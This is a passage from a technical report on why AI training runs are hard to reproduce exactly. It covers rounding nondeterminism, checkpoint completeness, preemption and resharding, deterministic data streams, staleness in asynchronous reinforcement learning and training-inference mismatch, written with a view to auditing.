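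In reinforcement learning, rounding differences can also change the training data, because they can change which token the model picks. The text from that token on is then different, and the reward may be too. The example model generates about 65.5 million tokens per step. If rounding changed only one choice in a million, about 66 choices would change in the first step of a rerun alone.

### How different the final models are

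Average loss varies little between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports on groups of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data differed, and 0.0082 when both did. A shift of 0.008 changes the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token by less than 1%. If the two sources of randomness added up independently, the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. Five models per group are too few to be sure, but the result fits earlier work by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one bit of the starting weights produces about as much variation as any other source. Controlling the seed but not the arithmetic may therefore do little to reduce this variation.

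*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and tested the models on 1,000 questions. Benchmark scores varied between training runs by roughly twice the error from the choice of questions, which was about ±3.4 percentage points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes estimating this variation from a single run, using the scatter of scores among its last few checkpoints.

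An average score on one test can also hide most of the variation between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-recognition model with six random seeds. The models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on recordings like those in the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on a different collection of recordings.

A model's scores can change even when its weights stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) varied settings such as the batch size and the number of GPUs. For two reasoning models in BF16, the standard deviation on AIME'24 was between 3.9 and 8.4 percentage points. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer counts for 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500 test, the same models varied by 1.6 points or less. Individual answers change more often than such averages suggest. Xin and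 colleagues found that changing only the server load altered 33 of 1,319 answers on a test of school maths.

These differences are usually negligible when judging whether a training method works or predicting a model's average score on a large test that resembles its training data, but not when measuring rare behaviours. A harmful behaviour could go from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2 in 10,000 without any visible effect on a 1,000-question benchmark. Chang and colleagues found that models from separate pretraining runs, even with the same seed, refused noticeably different harmful requests after the same safety training, while changing only the post-training seed made little difference. An auditor who reruns a developer's training and gets the same average scores therefore can't assume that the two models fail on the same prompts.

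Long reinforcement learning runs are the other exception, since small numerical differences can make training fail. In a comparison by Xin and colleagues, a run with ordinary kernels collapsed because the generating and training software computed slightly different token probabilities, while a run in which the probabilities matched bit for bit stayed stable.

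## What preemption and resharding do to a run

Rounding makes two runs diverge even when the cluster never changes. An interruption can cause much larger differences, because the restarted job may train on different examples, in a different order, in batches of a different size or with a different learning rate. This depends on what the checkpoint contains and how the software divides the work among the remaining machines.

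### One interruption of the example run

Suppose the example model's fine-tuning runs on 64 workers, each holding one replica of the model. Each worker processes 8 sequences per step, making up the batch of 512, and the job saves a checkpoint every 100 steps. Just after step 537, the cloud provider takes the machines back without warning, and only enough of them return for 48 workers. The job loads the checkpoint from step 500 and repeats steps 501 to 537, which cover 18,944 sequences.

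A warning would have avoided the repetition if it had left enough time to finish the current step and write a checkpoint. The sample script in *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel*, part of NVIDIA's manual for a fine-tuning program, requests 300 seconds' notice.

The restarted job also has to divide 512 sequences among 48 workers, which comes to 10⅔ each. One solution is uneven shares, with 32 workers taking 11 sequences and 16 taking 10. If gᵢ is worker i's average gradient over its nᵢ sequences, the correct average for the batch is

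g = (n₁g₁ + n₂g₂ + … + n₄₈g₄₈) / 512

Software that takes a plain average over the 48 workers gives each sequence on a less loaded worker 10% more influence than a sequence on any other worker. With the correct weights, the step differs from the one on 64 workers only in rounding.

Leaving each worker with 8 sequences and letting the batch shrink to 384 is simpler, and it can happen without anyone choosing it. Google's demonstration set the batch at one sequence per chip, so continuing on two of its three groups of 16 chips would have cut the batch from 48 to 32. AMD's guide lists a setting that reduces the batch size when needed "instead of failing". In the example, the 232,448 sequences that remain after step 500 would take about 605 steps in batches of 384, instead of the planned 454.

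When the batch shrinks from 512 to 384 sequences, the gradient becomes noisier, so engineers may lower the learning rate as well. For plain gradient steps, multiplying the rate by 384/512, or 0.75, keeps each sequence's influence on the weights the same. Multiplying it by √0.75, or about 0.87, keeps the amount of noise in each update the same. These choices lead to different final weights, and because all of them are reasonable, nobody can tell afterwards which one was used unless the job logged it.

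### What a complete checkpoint contains

NVIDIA's program saves the weights along with the optimizer state, the position in the schedule, the state of the random-number generators and the position in the data. If any of these is lost, the rest of the run changes.

Without the optimizer state, AdamW's two running averages restart from zero. Most versions of AdamW compensate by scaling the averages up in the early steps, which gives the first update the full length η for every weight, regardless of gradient size. Updates are normally shorter because successive gradients partly cancel out in the average mₜ. If the gradients were pure noise, a typical update with β₁ = 0.9 would be about 0.23η, so the first update after the reset would be about four times the usual length. The averages recover within a few dozen steps, but by then the weights differ from those of an uninterrupted run.

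The schedule sets the learning rate, which usually rises during a short warm-up and then declines. If the step counter resets to zero, the job repeats the warm-up and finishes with the rate too high. Changing the batch size can also disrupt a schedule that depends on step numbers. If the example job switches to batches of 384 and still stops at step 954, it leaves out about 58,000 of its 488,448 sequences, or 12%. Donaghy and colleagues avoided this problem in Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose training steps outsiders can check, by tying the learning rate to the number of tokens consumed. The rate followed the same curve even though they changed the batch size twice.

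If training uses dropout, which sets a random selection of the network's activations to zero, every step depends on random numbers. A job that has lost the random number generator's state draws different numbers and produces a different model, though one that should be about as good.

Losing the data position does the most damage. The job starts again from the first sequence, so by step 954 it has trained on the first 232,448 sequences twice and never reached the last 232,448, which are nearly half of the declared fine-tuning data.

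A stored checkpoint can also look complete when parts are missing. NVIDIA warns that when its program writes a checkpoint to cloud object storage, it saves the weights and optimizer state there but leaves the random-number state and data position on the training system. Anyone who copies the cloud folder can use the model but can't resume the run exactly. Interrupted saves are a smaller danger, because neither this program nor the one in Google's demonstration loads a checkpoint until every part is in place.

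### How examples get repeated or lost

Even a complete checkpoint may not be enough to resume a run exactly when the number of workers changes. NVIDIA's program can load the weights onto a different arrangement of GPUs, but it keeps the data position and random-number state in a separate file for each worker. A checkpoint from 64 workers would have 64 files of each kind, and there is no obvious way to divide them among 48 workers.

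A naive data loader might give each worker one block of the dataset and save only how many sequences each worker has read. The table shows what happens to 12 sequences when the number of workers drops from four to three after each worker has read two.

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block before the change | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Read before the change | 1, 2 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 | 10, 11 |
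| Block after the change | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 | – |
| Skipped as already read | 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 9, 10 | – |
| Read after the change | 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 11, 12 | – |

The model trains on sequences 4, 7, 8 and 11 twice and never on 6 or 9. In the example run, each of the 64 workers has read 4,000 of the 7,632 sequences in its block by step 500. If the 48 new workers each skip the first 4,000 sequences of their larger blocks and then read to the end, the run repeats 145,408 sequences and leaves out 81,408, a sixth of the dataset.

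Another naive loader, which assigns sequences to workers in turn, fails differently. If each worker again skips 4,000 sequences, the 48 workers resume at sequence 192,000, although the run had already reached 256,000, and repeat 64,000 sequences. If the job had grown to 80 workers, it would have resumed at sequence 320,000 and missed 64,000.

None of these mistakes crashes the job, and the configuration file and dataset hash match those of a correct run. A developer could therefore declare a dataset in good faith when the model had seen only five-sixths of it.

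### Recovery designs compared

Restarting from a complete checkpoint on the same number of workers changes the training least. The job repeats some work, but with deterministic software on the same kind of machines, it produces the same weights as an uninterrupted run. The other designs reduce the delay, but some of them change the training to do so.

In-place recovery changes the training no more than a restart does. In Google's demonstration, the model went back to its last checkpoint and repeated 88 steps. Waiting for a replacement worker took about 50 seconds, and loading the checkpoint took about 5. The engineers plan to take frequent snapshots in memory, so that fewer steps would have to be repeated.

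Salpekar and colleagues avoid the rewind by continuing without the affected replica. When they killed one of 12 replicas in a test on about 98,000 GPUs, the others retried the failed step and carried on with eleven-twelfths of the usual batch. A returning replica copies the others' weights and optimizer state from the end of the previous step. It then contributes a gradient of zero to the step in progress, and after the gradient exchange it has the same weights as the rest. It resumes its own data where it stopped, so the run trains on every batch exactly once, though some examples come later than planned.

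To test whether losing replicas harms the model, Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens, using 256 GPUs. They removed up to three replicas at once, for up to 4,000 steps. The loss fluctuated more during the failures but returned to the level of an uninterrupted run, and scores on four evaluation sets followed the same pattern. Lowering the learning rate with the square root of the number of healthy replicas smoothed the fluctuations and generally worked better than lowering it in proportion to that number. They concede that extrapolating from these runs to the full scale is questionable, since they could do only one short run at that scale. The tests are good evidence that the failures don't reduce average quality, but they didn't measure rare behaviours, which can differ between models with the same average scores.

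*ElasWave* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Huawei and several universities that is designed to keep a run on the course it would have followed if the cluster had never changed, which the paper calls computation consistency. The system keeps the batch size constant, so if three workers have two sequences each and one fails, the other two take three each. It also moves layers of the model between machines to even out the load, and corrects the average gradient when workers process different numbers of sequences. Each machine keeps copies of the random number generator states of others doing the same part of the work, so a sequence that moves to another machine gets the same random numbers as before.

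To test the random-number method, the engineers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on eight processors and removed one. *ElasWave* reports that the loss differed from that of an uninterrupted run by 0.2% on average when the random numbers didn't follow the data, and by 0.045% when they did. Scores on five benchmarks differed by 0.15 to 0.89 points without the method and by 0.02 to 0.59 points with it. The paper reports no repeated runs, and repeating the same fine-tuning with another seed can change scores by more than these amounts, so the loss figures are the better evidence. Backing up the optimizer state at every step, which lets the system continue without rewinding, slowed training by less than 1%.

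| Design | Work repeated | Batch size | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart from a checkpoint | Everything since the checkpoint | Same if the number of workers is the same | Same if the loader restores its position correctly |
| In-place recovery (Google) | Everything since the checkpoint | Same if the job waits for a replacement | As for a restart |
| Dropping a replica (Salpekar and colleagues) | The failed step | Smaller until the replica returns | Each batch once, some later than planned |
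| Moving work within a step (*ElasWave*) | At most about one step | Same | Same batch, divided differently |

Even *ElasWave* preserves the course of the run only approximately. The paper acknowledges that regrouping the work changes the order in which numbers are added and may cause small numerical differences.

### One data order for every cluster size

The loaders that repeat or lose examples all define the data order in terms of the workers. Donaghy and colleagues instead define a single stream of data that depends only on the training seed and the corpus, and then divide it among however many workers there are. The corpus has four sources, including web pages and code, and each source consists of many files called shards. Three random-number generators fix the order:

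1. A generator seeded with the training seed picks the source of the next document. The probabilities take document length into account, so that each source supplies its intended share of tokens.
2. For each source, a generator seeded with the training seed, a hash of the source's name and the epoch (the number of the current pass through that source) shuffles the shards.
3. For each shard, a generator seeded with the same three values and the shard's identity shuffles the documents.

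The loader joins the chosen documents into one sequence of tokens, with a separator after each document, and cuts the sequence into windows W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each window has 4,097 tokens, so the model can predict the next token at 4,096 positions. A fixed schedule assigns a consecutive range of windows to each training step, regardless of the number of workers. With R workers numbered from 0, worker r takes each window Wₘ in the step for which m mod R = r.

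With this method, step 501 of the example run would use windows 256,000 to 256,511 on any cluster. If there were 64 workers, each would take 8 windows. If there were 48, 32 of them would take 11 windows and the other 16 would take 10. Open-1B's software works best when the shares are equal. Open-1B's main phase used 288 small batches per step, which divide evenly among 48 or 32 GPUs but not among 40.

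The record needed to resume the stream is small and contains nothing about individual workers. It holds the number of documents taken from each source, each source's epoch, the exact state of the generator that picks sources, and the tokens left over after the last window was cut, since documents rarely end where windows do. Any number of workers can continue from this record without repeating or missing a window.

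Other random numbers need the same treatment. An ordinary generator updates its internal state with every draw, so each number depends on how many draws came before it on that machine. The counter-based generator that Donaghy and colleagues use to get the same numbers on different chips has no such history:

uᵢ = f(seed, i)

where i is a position in a fixed numbering. For dropout, i could encode the training step, the sequence, the layer and the place within the layer. A sequence would then get the same random numbers on any machine, and no machine would have to store or send another's generator state, as they do in *ElasWave*. Open-1B used no dropout, but Donaghy and colleagues generated its starting weights this way.

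Earlier systems used parts of this approach. Google trained its 540-billion-parameter model PaLM (2022) with a data pipeline in which the contents of a batch depended only on the step number, and its engineers could restart from any checkpoint and get bitwise identical results on the same setup. Levanter, a training library that Stanford researchers released in 2023, offered the same kind of guarantee across preemptions. MosaicML used the term "elastic determinism" for a data loader that kept examples in the same order when the number of GPUs changed.

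A fixed stream is useful for ordinary research too. Donaghy and colleagues trained a second model on exactly the same batches as Open-1B, but with standard PyTorch software and a different number format. They could therefore rule out the data as a cause of the difference in loss, which reached about 0.2 by the end.

### What still depends on the number of machines

Even with the same windows and random numbers, 48 workers generally won't produce the same bits as 64. With 64 workers, each adds up the gradients of every 64th window in the batch. With 48, each adds up the gradients of every 48th window, so the partial sums contain different terms and round differently.

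Open-1B's procedure for recomputing a step makes the dependence explicit. In Donaghy and colleagues' algorithm, the total number of workers, the number in each server and the number of small batches per worker are all inputs. Each worker first adds up the gradients of its own batches. The program then sums the workers within a server in ascending order and combines the servers in pairs. If the example's workers were in groups of eight, the final sum for 64 workers would be

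((G₁ + G₂) + (G₃ + G₄)) + ((G₅ + G₆) + (G₇ + G₈))

and for 48 workers it would be

((G₁ + G₂) + (G₃ + G₄)) + (G₅ + G₆)

where each G is one group's average gradient. The division that turns the sum into an average adds another difference. Multiplying by 1/8 is exact in binary arithmetic (except for the very smallest numbers), but 1/6 has no exact binary form.

An auditor with one GPU can still reproduce the step, because the program computes the original workers' gradients one at a time and adds them in the original order. The auditor needs to know how those workers were arranged. Open-1B used 48 GPUs throughout, so a single entry records the arrangement for the whole run. Donaghy and colleagues designed the data stream to survive a change in cluster size, but the released run did not test this.

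The dependence is at least as strong in systems that add and drop replicas. Salpekar and colleagues exchange gradients around a ring. They divide the gradients into as many portions as there are replicas and start summing each portion at a different replica. Going from 12 replicas to 11 therefore moves the boundaries between portions and changes the order of addition within them.

A run can avoid the problem by keeping the original division of work. The example job could continue with 64 logical workers on 48 machines, with 16 machines each doing the work of two workers. Kang and colleagues describe an earlier system, EasyScale, as keeping its logical layout fixed in this way. Each step would take about 45% longer, because the busiest machines would process 16 sequences per step, compared with 11 under uneven shares.

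For other elastic runs, the training record should give the number of workers at each step, how they were grouped and how many sequences each processed. These facts change only when the cluster does, so the example needs only two entries, one for steps 1 to 500 on 64 workers and one for steps 501 to 954 on 48. The record should also list steps that used data without changing the weights. Open-1B's software skipped five updates whenever the gradient was unusually large, which happened twice in 80,957 steps.

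### Abandoned branches and deliberate halts

The example run now has two versions of steps 501 to 537. The first, on 64 workers, ended when the machines were lost, and the final model descends only from the second. A step number therefore no longer identifies a single set of weights. Google's demonstration log has the same ambiguity because it repeats 88 step numbers. A developer can resolve it by giving each segment of the run its own identifier and recording the hash of the checkpoint it started from. The run's history then forms a tree, with one path leading to the released model.

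Abandoned branches can provide a useful check. Engineering problems split Open-1B's training into seven segments, each of which restarted from the latest checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the segment before, which tested whether the restart had restored everything. (Whether repeated steps count towards a model's training compute is a separate question.)

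An abandoned branch can also influence the final model, even though its weights are gone. PaLM's loss spiked about 20 times during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches. They skipped this data because of the spike on the abandoned branch, so someone with only the final branch's log couldn't tell why it was missing.

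Checkpointing software differs in how well it preserves these branches. NVIDIA's program never overwrites a completed checkpoint. If a rewound run reaches a step that already has one, the save fails, and the user has to delete the old checkpoint or choose a new folder. Deleting the old checkpoint removes the best evidence of the abandoned branch. The program keeps all completed checkpoints by default, but users can set it to keep only the most recent ones and a few it has marked, such as the best so far.

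A halt a company orders for safety reasons is technically a preemption too. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes procedures the company announced in August, after an earlier pause. Under these procedures, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run immediately if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

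A safety halt calls for more careful records than a hardware failure, partly because training may resume under different conditions. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes stronger containment, including offline environments for training and evaluation. A reinforcement learning run that continued from an old checkpoint in a new environment could generate different data from then on. After a hardware failure, engineers can usually discard the steps after the last checkpoint, but after a safety halt those steps may include the behaviour that caused the alarm. Operators should therefore save the run's state at the moment of the halt, even if they intend to resume from an earlier checkpoint.

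## Why reinforcement learning data cannot simply be regenerated

Reinforcement learning can't use a fixed data stream like Open-1B's, because the model generates its training text during the run. If a developer restarts from an old checkpoint, the model will usually generate different text, and training on it produces different weights.

### The training loop

Large reinforcement learning systems divide the work between generators, which run the model to produce rollouts, and a trainer, which updates the weights. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe an open-source system with which developers of later ones often compare their own. Its cycle has five steps:

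1. A controller sends tasks to the generators, which attempt them using their copy of the weights.
2. A reward service grades each finished attempt, for example by running tests on the code.
3. The controller stores the trajectory and its reward in a buffer.
4. Once the trainer has collected a full batch from the buffer, it updates the weights. It uses each trajectory only once.
5. The generators load the new weights.

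A policy version is the particular set of weights that generated a piece of text, and most systems number the versions in order of update. In the simplest case, where each batch comes entirely from the latest version wᵢ,

Dᵢ = G(wᵢ, z)

wᵢ₊₁ = U(wᵢ, Dᵢ)

where Dᵢ is the batch of trajectories and rewards, G covers generation and grading, and U is the trainer's update. The letter z stands for everything else that affects the batch, such as random numbers, the speed of each machine and the replies of outside tools. Each batch results from events that happen once, and it becomes a file only if someone saves it. The example run's 655 billion tokens would take up about 2.6 TB at four bytes each, a little more than two of its full checkpoints.

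Changing one attempt also changes how much the other attempts at the same task affect training. Suppose the model attempts a task eight times and passes twice, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest form of GRPO each pass counts as +0.75 and each fail as −0.25. In a rerun, one of the failed attempts samples a different token at one point and ends up passing, which raises the average to 0.375. The two original passes now count as +0.625 and the five remaining fails as −0.375, although their text hasn't changed.

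In a synchronous system, generation and training take turns. Every trajectory in a batch comes from the latest version of the model, but machines sit idle until the longest trajectory is finished. AReaL is asynchronous, so its generators keep working while the trainer updates the weights. This cut the training time of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 41.0 hours to 14.8 on the same number of machines. The final model scored 42.2% on the AIME'24 maths test, against 42.0% with synchronous training. Developers accept asynchronous training for speedups like this, even though it makes the data depend on the timing of hundreds of machines.

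### Generators on spot machines

Generators don't exchange gradients, so losing one doesn't stop the others, and developers can run them on cheap spot machines. *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a synchronous system that keeps its trainer on reserved machines and sends much of the generation to spot GPUs, which cost about a quarter as much per hour. In tests that replayed recorded spot availability, throughput was 1.51 to 1.97 times that of the reserved machines alone, and the same budget paid for 28% to 49% more training tokens.

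RLBoost's manager collects each answer token by token. When a machine disappears, the manager sends the prompt and the tokens so far to another machine, which processes them in one pass and continues the answer. Both machines use the same policy version, because the manager sends requests only to machines that have loaded the latest weights. But the ending might have been different if the first machine had disappeared a few seconds later, because the second machine may round differently and, unless the software transfers the random-number state, draws different random numbers.

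Restarting interrupted attempts from the prompt would be simpler, but it can bias the data. Longer attempts are more likely to be interrupted; if an attempt of 8,000 tokens has a 5% chance of interruption, one of 32,000 tokens has a chance of about 19%. Restarting replaces each interrupted attempt with a new sample, which may be shorter, so the surviving data would contain too many short answers.

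*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such generators at the Chinese technology company ByteDance. An autoscaler adds spot generators when tasks pile up and kills them without a grace period when the cluster needs the GPUs back. The TensorHub system lets a new generator copy the weights from any machine that already holds them. In tests with a 260-billion-parameter model and up to 24 spot GPUs, this made weight updates up to 4.8 times faster than ByteDance's earlier method.

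TensorHub gives every version a whole number but keeps only the recent versions its users request, such as the latest two. It can lose even those if the last stable machine holding a copy fails, and the generators then wait for the next version. This is reasonable for fast training, but the weights used to generate a trajectory may be gone a few minutes later. Keeping all 10,000 versions of the example model would take 2,000 TB.

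*SPOTLIGHT* (Lai, An and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators using spot machines, and the number of machines can influence which data it trains on. The generator starts each image from random noise determined by a seed. While the trainer is busy, the spot machines try many seeds with the previous policy version and keep those with the highest and lowest scores. The current version then generates the training images from those seeds. A planner decides how many seeds to try, partly based on how many spot GPUs are available, so a rerun with fewer GPUs could train on different images even if every seed is fixed. Training to a given quality cost 1.4 to 6.4 times less than with the systems used for comparison.

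When a spot machine gets notice of its removal, Spotlight saves the half-finished images so that another machine can complete them. If the machine shuts down before the save finishes, another machine starts the images again from the beginning.

### Trajectories from several policy versions

AReaL's generators stop mid-answer to load new weights, which raised generation throughput by 12% and 17% in tests with two model sizes. They discard the stored intermediate results for the text so far, known as the KV cache, recompute them with the new weights, and continue writing. A long answer can therefore contain segments from several versions of the model.

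Fu and colleagues prove that a trajectory generated by several model versions in turn is equivalent to one sampled from some single policy. The proof justifies training on the trajectory, but no checkpoint of that single policy exists. Regenerating the trajectory would therefore require every version involved and the token at which each took over. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an alternative in which each generator finishes its current small batch before loading new weights, so no trajectory mixes versions.

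Batches can still mix rollouts from different versions of the weights, because the trainer in an asynchronous system updates the weights as soon as enough rollouts have finished (*Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, 2026). The effect of completion order depends on the system. RLBoost also trains on rollouts as they arrive, but it uses all of a step's rollouts in that step, so a different order changes only the rounding. In AReaL, a rollout that finishes a minute later may go into a different update.

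In a system that filters its data, a delay can decide whether the trainer uses a trajectory at all. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, discard some finished trajectories when too many are waiting. With N trajectories in the pool and a target of N*, the share to reject is

r = (N − N*) / N

or zero if the pool is below its target. A pool of 12,000 with a target of 9,000 gives 25%, which the system averages with recent steps. A faster trainer or a few lost generators would have left fewer trajectories waiting and led to fewer rejections. At the same training time, the filtered runs scored 18.7% higher on average than unfiltered asynchronous ones, so the method has practical appeal. (The rejected text still cost computation, which matters to anyone counting it.)

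Li and colleagues choose what to discard mainly by staleness, which is how many updates the trainer has made since a version wrote the text. For a trajectory of T tokens that the trainer uses at version j, the average staleness is

k = (1/T) Σₜ (j − vₜ) = (1/T) Σₜ (c − vₜ) + (j − c)

where vₜ is the version that wrote token t, and c is the trainer's version when the trajectory was complete. The first term on the right builds up during generation and the second during the wait afterwards. Suppose version 100 wrote the first 5,000 tokens of an answer and version 102 wrote the last 3,000. The answer was complete at version 102, and the trainer used it at version 105. Its staleness is 1.25 from generation plus 3 from waiting, or 4.25 updates. Long answers tend to span more updates, so a filter based on age alone would tend to remove the harder problems. Li and colleagues therefore reduce the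 first term when the newer weights still give the old text a similar probability.

AReaL limits staleness by restricting how many attempts the generators may start. If N is the number of attempts so far, B the batch size, i the current version and η the permitted staleness, the rule is

⌊(N − 1) / B⌋ ≤ i + η

With the example run's batches of 8,192 trajectories and a staleness limit of η = 4, the generators can start at most 860,160 trajectories by version 100. The trainer has used 819,200 of these, so up to five batches are in progress or waiting. The *Asynchronous RL* page of AReaL's manual gives 2 to 8 as the typical range for the limit. *DORA* (2026) describes a similar limit that applies to each trajectory. *Laminar* (2025) sets no limit and reports that staleness depends only on how long an answer takes and how fast the trainer works, and typically stays under three versions.

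These systems also differ in what they keep about versions:

| System | Versions behind one training example | What the system keeps |
|---|---|---|
| RLBoost | One | The version that each generator has loaded |
| TensorHub | Depends on the training program | A number for each version, but only recent weights |
| Spotlight | One for the image, but the version before it chose the seed | The chosen seeds for the next iteration |
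| AReaL | Often several | A version number and log-probability for every token |
| Li and colleagues' system | Often several | The same as AReaL, and the version at completion |

The AReaL entry comes from AReaL's *RolloutWorkflow Reference*. Even a version number for every token doesn't always identify the weights that produced it, because two sets of weights can share a number after a rollback. The number is also little use for regenerating text if nobody saved the weights.

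### Correcting for stale data

Training on old text as if the current model had written it pushes the weights in a slightly wrong direction. The standard remedy is an importance weight, which is the probability that the current model gives a token divided by the probability it had when the generator chose it. A token that had a probability of 0.2 and now has 0.3 counts 1.5 times. If μ is the old policy, π the current one and f(a) the contribution of token a, the weights give the right average because

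Σₐ μ(a) · [π(a) / μ(a)] · f(a) = Σₐ π(a) · f(a)

AReaL combines this with a limit on how far one batch can move the model. For each token, the trainer maximises

(π_prox / π_behav) · min( u A, clip(u, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ), with u = π_θ / π_prox

Here π_behav is the token's probability under the model version that generated it, π_prox is its probability just before the current training step, and π_θ is its probability under the weights during the step. A measures how much better than expected the attempt turned out. The clip function replaces any u outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest endpoint.

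Fu and colleagues tested the correction on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With a staleness limit of 4, the model scored 42.2% on AIME'24 with the correction and 23.3% without it. With no limit on staleness, the corrected score fell to 36.9%. They ran each setting once, and the uncorrected score was higher at a limit of 8 than at 4, so the individual numbers are uncertain. The gap between the corrected and uncorrected scores is still large at every limit from 4 to 8.

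The correction makes stale data usable, but it doesn't make a run repeatable. Two runs could both apply it correctly and still take different steps, because it adjusts the average over everything the old version might have written, whereas a training step uses the particular text that the old version did write.

### When generator and trainer disagree

Generators and trainers usually run different software because generators write one token at a time, while trainers process whole sequences. Even with identical weights, the two programs give the same token slightly different probabilities, which researchers call training-inference mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter model solving a maths problem. The generator wrote "The problem states that there exist real numbers",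 but the training software's most likely continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break.

The importance weight then contains two different effects. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates them. If q is the generator's probability for a token, p the training software's probability with the same weights, and p′ its probability after some updates, then

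p′ / q = (p′ / p) · (p / q)

The first ratio measures what the model has learned, and the second measures only the difference between the generator and trainer programs. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 30-billion-parameter model, the two programs assigned different probabilities to 88.2% of tokens, and the typical difference was 65% to 96% as large as the change from one training step. Two runs of the same program with the same settings differed almost as much as the generator and trainer did, so running the generators again won't reproduce the original probabilities.

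The differences don't cancel out, because the generator more often picks tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the trainer does. Over hundreds of steps, this can make a run collapse, as it did in Xin and colleagues' comparison. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* and Zhu and colleagues both report a collapse for the 30-billion-parameter model. In Zhu and colleagues' run, the model's AIME'24 score fell from 34.3% to 2.2% by step 300, while a run without mismatch reached 36.7%. Each team reported a single collapsed run, but the similarity of their results makes chance an unlikely explanation for this model.

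Training can avoid a collapse without exact agreement. Capping the second ratio at 2 and using it as an importance weight delayed the collapse by only 20 steps, but Zhu and colleagues avoided it with a combination of corrections, starting from step 200. That run scored 35.8%, close to the score of the run without mismatch. The corrections made each step take 35% to 47% longer.

### Exact agreement and its cost

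VeXact, the generator built for *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch*, removes the mismatch by running the trainer's own kernels with a fixed order of addition. It was meant as a diagnostic tool, and in Zhu and colleagues' tests, each training step took 7.31 to 10.88 times as long with it as with ordinary software.

Zhu and colleagues' system, UniMatch, lets the generator and trainer divide the work differently without affecting the result. Where possible, each GPU computes complete outputs, which UniMatch only has to put side by side. Elsewhere, UniMatch converts the partial results to integers before adding them. Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition gives the same total in any order, as long as the numbers fit in the integer format. The conversion still rounds each number, but in the same way in the generator and the trainer. UniMatch takes 0.98 to 1.04 times as long as ordinary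 software.

Over 300 training steps and 16.6 billion tokens, the generator and trainer gave identical probabilities for every token. The trainer's peak memory use was 21% to 34% higher in one long step. Each new type of model operation that adds numbers in this way also needs new code in both programs. Even so, the result answers most of the objection that exact agreement takes too many resources, at least for models of about 30 billion parameters on 64 GPUs.

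### What remains irreproducible

UniMatch guarantees only that the generator and trainer agree on the probabilities. The trainer's gradients can still change with the number of GPUs that share a long sequence, because UniMatch uses the standard kernel for the backward pass of attention. If a rerun divides sequences differently, its weights can differ after the first update, and a different model will then generate the next batch of text. The guarantee also requires GPUs that return the same bits for each instruction. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the generator and trainer can disagree even with identical kernels if the generator's weights are out of date.

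The example developer could regenerate a self-contained answer from its prompt if it also solved the gradient problem, kept all the weights and derived every random number from its position, as Open-1B's software does. Rerunning the whole loop would still require knowing when each generator loaded new weights, which attempts finished first and which ones the system rejected. No seed determines these events, since they depend on network delays, machine speeds and preemptions. The developer would have to record them during the run and force the rerun to follow the record.

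Outside tools are harder to control. A trajectory may include a web page that has since changed, search results that now come in a different order, or a reply from a service that has closed. Saving the replies helps only while the rerun makes the same requests, because a new request has no saved reply.

Graders can also change. A program might pass a timed test on an idle server and fail it on a busy one. Lai and colleagues run their grader models as a service outside the training cluster, and an operator could update them without changing the training code. Reflection revised its judge model's instructions during Beam's run, so the same answer could have earned different rewards in different weeks.

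For reinforcement learning with live tools, the sceptic's second premise is therefore right that the data can't be regenerated from a checkpoint and settings. But a developer who saved the trajectories and rewards can feed them back into the trainer. The problem then becomes recomputing updates on a fixed dataset.

### A model's history as a graph

The other models that write fine-tuning answers or grade rollouts have training histories of their own. For example, the base models in Fu and colleagues' experiments were Alibaba's Qwen models that had been fine-tuned on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, so their initial weights came from one model and their fine-tuning text from another. Fu and colleagues, a third team, then trained them further with reinforcement learning using AReaL.

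A lineage graph shows such a history, with a node for each model and an arrow from each parent to its child. Suppose the example developer fine-tunes its base model on answers from another company's old assistant. It then trains the result with rewards from a grader model, which itself learned from the old assistant's judgments. This produces a specialist. For the release, the developer averages the specialist's weights with those of the base. The graph has five nodes and six arrows:

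| Parent | Child | What the child received |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Specialist | Starting weights |
| Old assistant | Specialist | 2 billion tokens of fine-tuning answers |
| Old assistant | Grader | Examples of good and bad judgments |
| Grader | Specialist | Rewards for 81.9 million trajectories |
| Base | Release | Half of each averaged weight |
| Specialist | Release | The other half |

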